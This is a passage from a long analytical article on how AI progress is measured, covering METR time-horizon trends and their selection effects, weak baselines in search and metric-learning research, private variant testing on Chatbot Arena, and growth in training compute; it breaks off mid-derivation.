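METR doesn't test every release. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and the staff prioritize models whose results bear on the risks of autonomous AI. METR then labels some of the tested models state of the art and fits the trend to those. On the original tasks, 17 of 33 models had the label, and on the new tasks, 11 of 14 have it. Ge and colleagues, who disputed the trend in 2026, used a version of the data in which 15 of 28 models had the label.

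The share rose partly because METR retested fewer weak models. It left out 19 of the original 33 models. Some were no longer available and some needed a lot of extra engineering, but others had been so far behind the frontier at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend.

METR's January announcement lists enough horizons on the original tasks to compare the slopes roughly. The calculation below, which is not METR's own, uses 13 models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Ten set a record within the list, and the other three (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came within about 20% of the record at the time. The last two rows add invented models with a quarter of the frontier's horizon, to show how releases far below the frontier could affect the slope.

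| Models in the fit | Doubling time | R² | Typical distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 record-setting models | 169 days | 0.94 | a factor of 1.4 |
| All 13 models | 171 days | 0.94 | a factor of 1.4 |
| All 13, each with a weaker twin released the same day | 171 days | 0.71 | a factor of 2.2 |
| All 13, plus five weaker models from 2025 | 195 days | 0.68 | a factor of 2.0 |

Including the three models that narrowly missed setting a record barely changes the doubling time. The same is true on the new tasks, where the doubling time for the eight listed models is 131 days with or without Claude Opus 4, the only one that didn't set a record.

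Including much weaker models in the fit increases the scatter and lowers R², the share of the variation in log horizon that the line accounts for. It changes the slope only if those models are unevenly spread over time. Pairing every model with a weaker one released at the same time lowers the whole line without changing its slope. If the weaker models are all from 2025, however, the recent end of the line drops and the doubling time grows by 24 days, even though the frontier has not changed.

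A line fitted to every model METR has tested would probably understate progress, for the same reason that adding small models distorted the median ECI score. Many of the older models METR tested, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, were at the frontier when they came out, but its update log also records its first results for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models in 2025.

So the high R² of the frontier line is partly a result of selection. It shows that the record has risen smoothly, but a new model picked at random may not land near the line. Using the line to forecast when a typical open-weight model will have a given capability would produce a date that is too early.

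### Models that have outgrown the tasks

Tasks of known length can only measure horizons up to a limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mythos was the last model METR added. By August, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon.

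The problem also affects horizons shorter than 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, because a task is more likely to be ranked among the longest if its length was overestimated.

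Barry's note tries several reasonable changes to the analysis, and most of them lower the result for Opus 4.6:

- Using only the private tasks reduces its horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference comes from a few public machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% cut is possible.
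- Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success reduces the horizon to 9 hours.

Better results on very short tasks can, surprisingly, shorten the 50% horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few careless failures make the fitted curve shallower. The shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks and crosses 50% later. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, the 50% horizon falls, and the 80% horizon almost doubles. For a model in the middle of the range, plenty of tasks on both sides of the crossing point constrain the fit. Opus 4.6 has few tasks beyond that point, so the shape of the curve largely determines its estimated horizon.

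The ceiling affects the frontier line first, because the best models reach it first. METR could keep measuring typical releases with the same tasks, perhaps for another year if they trail the frontier by as much as they do on the ECI. If analysts leave out the doubtful measurements near the ceiling, the frontier line loses its newest points, and a reader could mistake the gap for a pause in progress. If they include them, the recent slope depends mainly on their choice of curve. Forecasters watching for dangerous capabilities therefore lose a reliable measurement when the models become most relevant to them.

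In a January post for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, had already warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026). In METR's latest statement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported rapid gains in the skills that AI research needs and added in the title that these are "getting harder to measure".

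### Whether the method produces the trend

A line through record-setting models can never go down, and a logistic curve turns almost any rise in test scores into a longer horizon, so a sceptic might conclude that the trend is nearly automatic. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) makes a milder version of this argument, suggesting that horizons may add little information beyond the percentage of tasks solved. It also notes that only 14 tasks covered the range from 1 to 4 hours, where the frontier was for much of 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even by accident.

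Selecting record-setting models guarantees that the line rises, but not that it rises at a steady rate. If progress had stalled for two years or jumped tenfold in a month, the chart would have shown it. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates the horizons, so the exponential growth comes from the data.

Their reanalysis partly supports shash42, though. They gave every task its own difficulty, inferred from which of 26 AI models solved it, and let that difficulty deviate from a linear relation with the logarithm of human time. They then estimated an ability score for each model, and after rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The trend in ability is therefore about as straight as METR's. Human times add little to the comparison between models and mainly serve to express the result in hours.

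Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows how much harder a month-long task is than a week-long one. Anyone who extends the trend line to month-long projects assumes that difficulty keeps rising with the logarithm of time as it did below 30 hours.

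Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertain task lengths and with people's failed attempts included. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor changes the height of the trend line but not its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

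### Exponential or S-shaped growth

Ge and colleagues argued that the same data fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. Growth on their curve starts to slow at the inflection point, in June 2025. If they were right, frontier progress was already slowing when they published.

Later models count against this, whether growth is measured in hours or in doublings. In hours, a standard logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The record in June 2025 was between o3's 2.0 hours, from April, and GPT-5's 3.6 hours, from August, so the curve should level off between 4 and 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours that November, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so that result alone can't rule out a 7-hour limit, but three months later METR had to warn about readings above 16 hours. In doublings,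 growth should have slowed after June 2025, but the horizon doubled about every 104 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, faster than the 131-day trend.

METR's more general reason for not fitting a logistic trend is that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential. Until growth visibly slows, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of where the curve will level off. This is a good reason to doubt any particular date for a slowdown, but it doesn't show that growth will remain exponential. A slowdown at time horizons above 16 hours would also be hard to detect with the current tasks.

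METR also found that an exponential trend fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. With later data the choice is less clear. Jonas Moss concluded in a February 2026 reanalysis that METR's data "can't distinguish between trajectories". Epoch AI's comparison, which included METR's horizons, likewise found that several accelerating curves predicted almost equally well. A forecaster can use these data to estimate the recent speed, but not to determine whether it will hold for the next two years.

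### The forecast of a 24-hour horizon

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record then was about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend was real. The forecast's 20th percentile was about 15 hours and its 80th was about 40.

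Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. One more doubling, to 24 hours, would come in mid-June 2026 on the 131-day trend and in August on the slower trend since 2019. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra found the results on individual tasks more persuasive than the wide interval. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

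Cotra was already forecasting the frontier, so the low estimate didn't come from confusing the best models with typical ones. It came largely from giving a lot of weight to the years before 2024. The choice of period still matters when the forecast starts from Opus 4.6:

| Doubling time | Models used | Implied horizon on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 197 days | Since 2019 | 38 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 69 hours |
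| 89 days | Since 2024 | 157 hours |

All three figures are far above METR's 16-hour limit, so its current tasks can't show which is closest.

Some analysts now fill the gap by converting ECI scores into time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared one such conversion with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal research work. The converted frontier horizon for 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the difference comes from comparing the frontier with particular companies' models. When Naam matched the conversions to the same models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

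The rest probably comes from differences in the kind of work, as well as errors in the conversion. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas company research depends on context, other people and vague goals. METR warns that its horizons describe what a newly hired contractor could do, and that models do worse on messier tasks. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks, as the fits to Opus 4.6 showed.

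For dangerous capabilities, the better guide depends on the task. A plan that requires months of improvisation among people is more like the company research, so a forecast from METR's line could be much too early. Breaking into a computer is closer to METR's tasks because success is easy to check, although a forecast for hacking needs horizons measured on hacking tasks. Cotra thought in March that AI agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on very precisely specified software projects, such as writing a C compiler. For such projects, METR's published line would give a date that is too late.

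## Research leaderboards and Chatbot Arena: top scores that overstated progress

METR runs its own evaluations, so it controls how each model is tested. Most published scores come from researchers and companies with a stake in the result, who choose what to compare their work with and which results to publish. Those choices can make progress look faster than it is. When researchers rechecked older work on document search and image similarity, most of the published gains disappeared. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only one. Estimates of how much this raised the winners' scores range from about 11 points to about 100.

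### Document search, 1998 to 2008

A document retrieval system receives a query and ranks the documents in a collection by relevance. Since 1992, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has organized the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where teams run their systems on the same documents and queries, and human assessors judge which documents are relevant. Researchers kept using the old collections for years, so anyone can compare a 2008 result with the teams' results from 1998.

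The usual score is mean average precision. For each relevant document in a query's ranking, researchers calculate what share of the documents up to and including it are relevant, then average these shares. If the only two relevant documents rank first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and their average is 0.75. The system's score is the mean of these averages over all the queries.

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected the scores that researchers had reported at two leading conferences over a decade. Dozens of experiments showed improvements, and many researchers called theirs statistically significant. If the improvements had built on one another, scores would have risen over the years. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues from the same year, found no upward trend in ordinary search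 across the 108 papers surveyed. Many results from 2008 were below the median TREC system of a decade earlier, and only three papers contained a score that beat the best automatic system from the original TREC round. Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection, higher than all but four of the results published after its release.

Researchers published many gains, but the total gain was close to zero because they kept comparing their systems with weak baselines, the older systems used as reference points. A team that raised a baseline score from 0.18 to 0.21 could report a gain of 17%, although free software already scored 0.248.

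The best original system is a demanding standard, because the winner among many entries is partly lucky. But the TREC teams did not know which documents the assessors would mark as relevant, and later researchers could look this up. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) raised a more serious objection to the comparison. The best original systems had often used long descriptions of what the searcher wanted, while many later papers used only a short title. When the comparison was limited to short queries, later researchers had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection, and on two collections most published results beat it. "No improvement" is therefore too strong, though many of the baselines were still weak.

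In another test, which did not rely on published papers, Armstrong, Moffat and Webber ran five public search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005. Raw scores from different years are not comparable because each year's queries differ in difficulty, so they used the same 17 configurations as a baseline for every year. Relative to that baseline, neither the best nor the median TREC entries had improved, so the choice between the best and the typical result made no difference in this field. Progress was still possible on other tasks, and published scores kept rising on one web task in which systems look for the key pages on a broad topic.

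### Image similarity, 2006 to 2019

Metric learning trains a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. Image search and face verification both use it. Researchers in this field mostly competed on the loss function, the formula that penalizes the network's errors during training. Two classic examples are the contrastive loss and the triplet loss. The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls the lists for matching images together and pushes the others apart. The triplet loss requires an image's list to be closer to a matching image's list than to a non-matching one's by some margin.

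Many later metric learning papers reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss and nearly 1.5 times that of the triplet loss. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retrained 14 methods with the same network, image processing and optimizer. They tuned each method with 50 rounds of automated search, using only the training half of the image classes. They then trained it ten times with the best settings and averaged the results on the other half.

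The table compares the contrastive loss with the 12 methods from 2016 to 2019. Each score is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Median newer method | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200) | 68.1 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| Cars (Cars196) | 81.8 | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| Products (SOP) | 73.1 | 74.8 | 76.2 |

The best newer method is slightly worse than the contrastive loss on the bird dataset and 4 to 5% better on the other two. It beats the triplet loss by 5 to 8%. On a stricter measure, which checks many neighbours instead of one, the gains over the contrastive loss are larger, up to 13% on cars. The field made some progress, but far less than its papers suggested.

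Musgrave and colleagues traced part of the difference to a 2016 paper that computed the contrastive loss on only half as many pairs as there were images in each training batch, or 16 of a possible 496 pairs for a batch of 32. It also set the triplet loss's margin to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later researchers copied the low scores instead of rerunning the old methods.

Other papers changed the network as well as the loss function. A widely cited 2017 paper compared its method, running on a network called ResNet50, with older methods running on GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 48.7% on bird images and GoogleNet scored 41.1%. Many researchers also checked accuracy on the test set during training and reported the highest score among the run's checkpoints.

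### Why neither the record nor the median measures the method

The reported gain from a new method has three parts:

reported gain = true gain + shortfall of the old method − shortfall of the new one

A method's shortfall is the difference between the score it could reach with good tuning and its score in the paper. Suppose an old method could reach 70 but scores 50 in the paper, while a new one could reach 71 and scores 70. The reported gain is then 20 points, though the true gain is only 1. Researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than a rival's, so the error tends to favor the new method.

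In metric learning, both the record and the median of published scores would have risen as researchers adopted better networks. Those gains were partly real, so the record was a reasonable guide to how well the best system could match photographs, with some allowance for test-set tuning. The mistake was to credit the gains to the loss functions. In document search, by contrast, the best scores would have stayed nearly flat, which fairly reflected the lack of progress. The error there came from treating each paper's gain over its own baseline as a step forward.

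Adding up such gains also assumes that a technique helps a strong system as much as a weak one. Kharazmi and colleagues tested this on 71 TREC entries of varying quality, using six techniques for making search results more diverse. A significant improvement on a weak system was a poor predictor of improvement on a strong one, and some techniques made strong systems worse.

### The same fault in language-model research

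Weak baselines are still common. In 2021, Narang and colleagues used the same code to test many proposed changes to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, and found that most did not help. According to *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, a 2026 follow-up found the same for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

The closest modern counterpart to the metric-learning study concerns mathematical reasoning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested small open-weight models that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems, or with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on worked solutions. They used the same hardware and software for all the models and chose the best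 settings for each. They ran each of the smaller tests ten times because one of them, the AIME 2024 competition, has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model's score on the small tests could vary by 5 to 15 points between runs when only the random seed changed.

Many of the reinforcement-learning results came from training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, a small version of DeepSeek's R1. It scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 in the retest. The developers of three models called Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but in the retest those models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7%, with no statistically significant improvement.

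Here the best and the typical result did differ. Two of the nine retrained models were trained to give shorter answers, so it is fairer to exclude them. The other seven had a median score of 32.0% on AIME 2024, about 3 points above the starting model. The best of them, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0%, a gain of 8 points. On the newer AIME 2025, the median gain was under 2 points and DeepScaleR's was again 8. A forecaster who used the median would have concluded that reinforcement learning barely worked on this model, even though one recipe clearly worked.

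The gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better. Fine-tuning with OpenThinker raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. For the reinforcement-learning models built on Alibaba's mathematics models, the measured gain depended heavily on the baseline. One of them, Oat-Zero, scored 79.4% on a 500-problem mathematics test, which was 15 points above the raw model it started from but 3.5 points below Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

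Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven popular reinforcement-learning papers from 2025 and found that most under-reported the starting model's score. In one, the researchers reported that training with random rewards raised the score on the same 500-problem test by 21.4 points, from about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the starting model at 64.3%. From that level, the same final score would be a gain of only about 6 points.

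This subtraction may overcorrect. A reader commenting on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, the forum version of the analysis, pointed out that better testing might also raise the trained model's score, leaving the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting both models would be better, but as far as they knew, the trained models were not public. Their evidence therefore shows that the published gains are unreliable, but not how large the true gains are.

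*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retested methods for reducing false statements. Most changed scores in the direction originally reported, but none fully reproduced the published results. Some reruns used less training than the originals, which may explain part of the shortfall.

A weak baseline often means that the older model was better than anyone had measured, and that better elicitation, such as a correct prompt format or enough room for a long answer, would have revealed this. If the ability were dangerous, the danger would have existed before the new method appeared. A forecaster relying on the published numbers would date the danger too late and overestimate how fast the ability was growing.

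### How Chatbot Arena rates models

On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Simple win rates would be unfair, since a model could do well by facing weak opponents. The operators instead fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating R so that the predicted results match the votes as closely as possible:

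chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings have an even chance of winning. A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change the predictions.

Arena ratings can be used to compare two models that were never matched directly if both were matched against some of the same models. Comparing models from different years therefore depends on a chain of votes linking old models to new ones. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Arena had almost stopped including 205 of 243 public models in votes without officially announcing it, and argued that such removals make the ratings less reliable. This is a greater risk for long-run growth rates calculated from Arena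 ratings than for comparisons between two current models.

### Many private tests, one published score

Singh and colleagues, many of them from Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, also found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once. By collecting votes between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when the separate leaderboard for images was included. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the company with 27 variants made public one model, which took second place. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

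As with benchmark records, part of the best variant's lead comes from luck and disappears as new votes arrive. The rest is a lasting advantage with Arena voters, though not necessarily on other tasks.

The size of the combined effect is uncertain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports incompatible results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, and that Singh and colleagues had picked this spread arbitrarily. The objection is sound, and neither figure measures what companies gained.

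Singh and colleagues also ran two small tests on the real leaderboard. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the identical models' margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. The first test therefore shows only ordinary noise, but a company that may publish the better of two scores still benefits from that noise.

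LMArena estimates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes boost a score by about 11 points, and that the boost falls to zero as fresh votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical models would be about 14 points too high on average. Both figures cover only the effect of luck. If the variants really differ, the company also gains by picking a better model, and fresh votes do not remove that gain. LMArena considers this second gain beneficial, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

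Real variants are also related to one another, which reduces the effect of luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants may need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The number depends on how closely the variants' scores move together, which outsiders cannot observe. Variants that answer individual questions similarly can still have overall scores that are much less closely related. In one family of closely related models, the correlation was 0.90 across individual questions but only 0.46 for the overall score, because one small test contributed most of the noise.

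In its first public reply, LMArena said it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a company can still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores, and that the hidden scores would show how reliably the company builds good models. The leaderboard therefore records the best variant and leaves out the typical one. LMArena later said it would explicitly allow every company to test several variants. If a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena also planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

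### The gap between first and tenth place

Lower-ranked models on Chatbot Arena were catching up with the leader. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, put the gap between the first and tenth models at 11.9% in its 2024 edition and at 5.4% by early 2025. The newest edition, *AI Index Report 2026*, has a section titled "Model Performance Converges at the Frontier".

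These ratings, like the ECI, have an arbitrary zero, so percentages are a poor unit. At ratings of around 1,300, the two percentages correspond to gaps of about 150 and 70 points between the leader and the tenth model, so the tenth-place score rose by about 80 points more than the top score. The leader would have beaten the tenth model in about 70% of votes at first and about 60% later.

Part of this narrowing comes from a larger pool of models. If the number of ranked models grew from 50 to 200 and their abilities kept the same bell-curve spread, the expected gap between first and tenth place would shrink by about a fifth. The actual gap shrank by more than half, so most of the narrowing has another cause. One possible cause is that the leading companies released more variants of their best models, which can fill several of the top ten places without any other company catching up.

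Tenth place among some 200 models is also far from typical, at about the top 5%. The gap between the best and the median model on the ECI showed no clear trend over a longer period, so the Arena result is evidence of convergence among the leaders only. Arena users also vote mostly on everyday requests, so two models that look equally good to them may differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer network.

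### When an inflated score changes the growth rate

As with luck in benchmark records, constant inflation cancels out, and only a change in it affects the growth rate:

measured growth = true growth + (inflation now − inflation before)

Suppose the best model truly improves by 100 rating points each year. If private testing begins in the first year and inflates the top score by 40 points, measured growth that year is 140. If the operators then stop the practice and the inflation disappears, measured growth the next year is 60, and a forecaster could mistake the correction for a slowdown.

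Starting to test several variants and publish only the best score distorts measured growth more than continuing to do so. If we assume, as in one version of Singh and colleagues' simulation, that 20 variants add 50 points, a company that goes from one variant to 10 gains about 41 points. Going from 10 to 27 adds only about 12 more, because each extra variant adds less.

Weak baselines have a similar effect. Metric-learning researchers all copied the same low score for the contrastive loss, a method from 2006, and this exaggerated every later method's improvement over it by the same amount. The low score did not affect comparisons among the later methods, but differences in networks and tuning made those comparisons less reliable.

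Training on Arena data is another source of inflation, and it can keep growing. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. In their test, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70% lifted its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts. LMArena objected that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters. If it does, companies that collect more data each year could keep raising their ratings without a matching improvement elsewhere, and new votes would not reveal this.

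The top score also depends more on luck as the leading models converge. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues could not reliably separate the top 13 of 173 models. When they redrew the tasks at random, the two tied leaders came first only 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third model 26.4%. Luck affects the tenth-place score less, because a model in the middle of a close group is about as likely to have had bad luck as good.

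## Training compute: growth rates under different rules for choosing models

Analysts use growth in training compute as a stand-in for growth in capability partly because a lucky set of questions or a weak baseline can inflate a benchmark gain but doesn't affect how much compute a developer used to train a model. Choosing the largest models instead of a broader sample also changes measured growth less for compute than for test scores. Since 2010, training compute has grown about 4 to 5-fold a year under most rules for choosing models, although growth rates over a year or two can differ widely from one rule to another.

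### An input that is easy to count

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) attributed AI progress to better algorithms, more data and more compute, and said that only compute is easy to measure. OpenAI estimated that training AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. It multiplied the number of chips (two) by their peak speed, the training time (about five and a half days) and the share of peak speed that chips typically reach (33%). Counting the network's operations directly gave nearly the same answer.

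Compute also predicts performance fairly well. In 2024 Epoch AI called it the best available predictor of broad capabilities and estimated that larger scale explained about two-thirds of language models' improvement over the previous decade.

Training compute measures what developers put in, and capability can speed up even when compute growth does not. Growth in the ECI frontier went from 6 to 14 points a year when reasoning models arrived, while the estimated growth of training compute stayed close to its earlier rate, so a forecaster who watched only compute would have missed the change. The usual compute figures also cover only the final training run. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that developing a model, including experiments and failed runs, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run alone.

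### Why the 2018 estimate was so fast

OpenAI based its estimate on 15 systems from 2012 to 2017, choosing well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate their training compute. Compute in this group doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 10-fold a year. It rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017.

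Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems going back to 1952. They separated "large-scale" models, whose compute was unusually high for their time, from "regular-scale" ones. The cutoff was 0.76 standard deviations above the average, on a logarithmic scale, for models published around the same time. They first picked the large-scale models by eye and then found a cutoff that matched. Their doubling times, in months, depend heavily on the dates:

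| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 (from 2015) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 (from 2015) |

Over roughly OpenAI's period, the larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. The longer period therefore changed the estimate much more than the increase from 15 models to 31 did.

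The doubling time is longer for the whole period than for either half because the first half's trend line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second half's starts about 20 times lower. DeepMind's Go programs, which used huge amounts of compute, came at the very end of the first half and made that half's line steeper. OpenAI's data ended at the same point.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred another explanation. They thought that large companies had started a separate trend in late 2015 by spending far more than anyone before, and that OpenAI had fitted one line through both these companies' models and regular-scale ones. The steady growth in training compute for regular-scale models supports this, but Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that the two groups were distinct.

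Extending OpenAI's line soon gave figures that were much too high. In spring 2021, Lyzhov calculated in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that staying on the line would require a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the line would have reached roughly 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2,000 times less.

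The record for training compute could also understate growth. By the estimates of the time, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. A forecast based on that growth would have been far too low for GPT-4, which used almost 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 less than three years later.

Both errors depended partly on an uncertain estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. Epoch AI's later list of notable models puts it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/200 of the figure implied by OpenAI's chart. The difference may come from whether the program's simulated games count as training. With the lower figure, AlphaGo Zero didn't set a record, and the largest run by October 2017 was Google's 2016 translation system. On this basis, the record doubled about every 4.4 months from AlexNet to October 2017 and about every 5.6 months from then until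 GPT-3, so the pause disappears.

### Four ways to choose models, compared in 2024

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 notable models released since 2010. It compared growth rates for all notable models, "frontier" models (those in the top 10 by training compute at release), language models, and the largest models from each of three companies.

| Models included | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
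|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | From 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Top 10 at release | From 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Top 10 at release | From about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months |
| All notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
| Top 10 language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's largest | From August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5 to 10.2 | 5.0 months |
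| Google DeepMind's largest | From July 2012 | 4.9× | 3.8 to 6.1 | 5.2 months |
| Meta's largest | From July 2015 | 7.1× | 4.8 to 10.1 | 4.2 months |

Epoch AI summarized these results as growth of 4- to 5-fold a year. The main exception is the 9.5-fold rate for all notable language models, which started out much smaller than the largest game-playing and image models and caught up around 2020. After that, the largest language models grew at about the same rate as the rest of the frontier. Extrapolating the 9.5-fold rate would have meant assuming that this catch-up growth would continue after language models had taken the lead.

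The estimated growth rate changes little with the number of top models included. For every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, training compute grew by a factor of 5.15 to 5.44 a year since 2010. In a separate analysis of growth since 2018, Epoch AI found a factor of about 4.2 a year, with no statistically significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15.

Changing the type of rule affects the measured growth rate more. When Epoch AI applied its older cutoff of 0.76 standard deviations to the same data, the training compute of the largest models grew 3.7-fold a year since 2010, compared with 5.3-fold for the top 10.

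The growth rates for all notable models and for frontier models also agreed less closely in earlier data. Using only data from before GPT-3's release, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, respectively, for the largest training run in March 2023, a ninefold difference. GPT-4, released that month, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

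### Why the best and the typical grow at similar rates

Suppose each model's training compute C follows

log₁₀ C = a + g · t + ε

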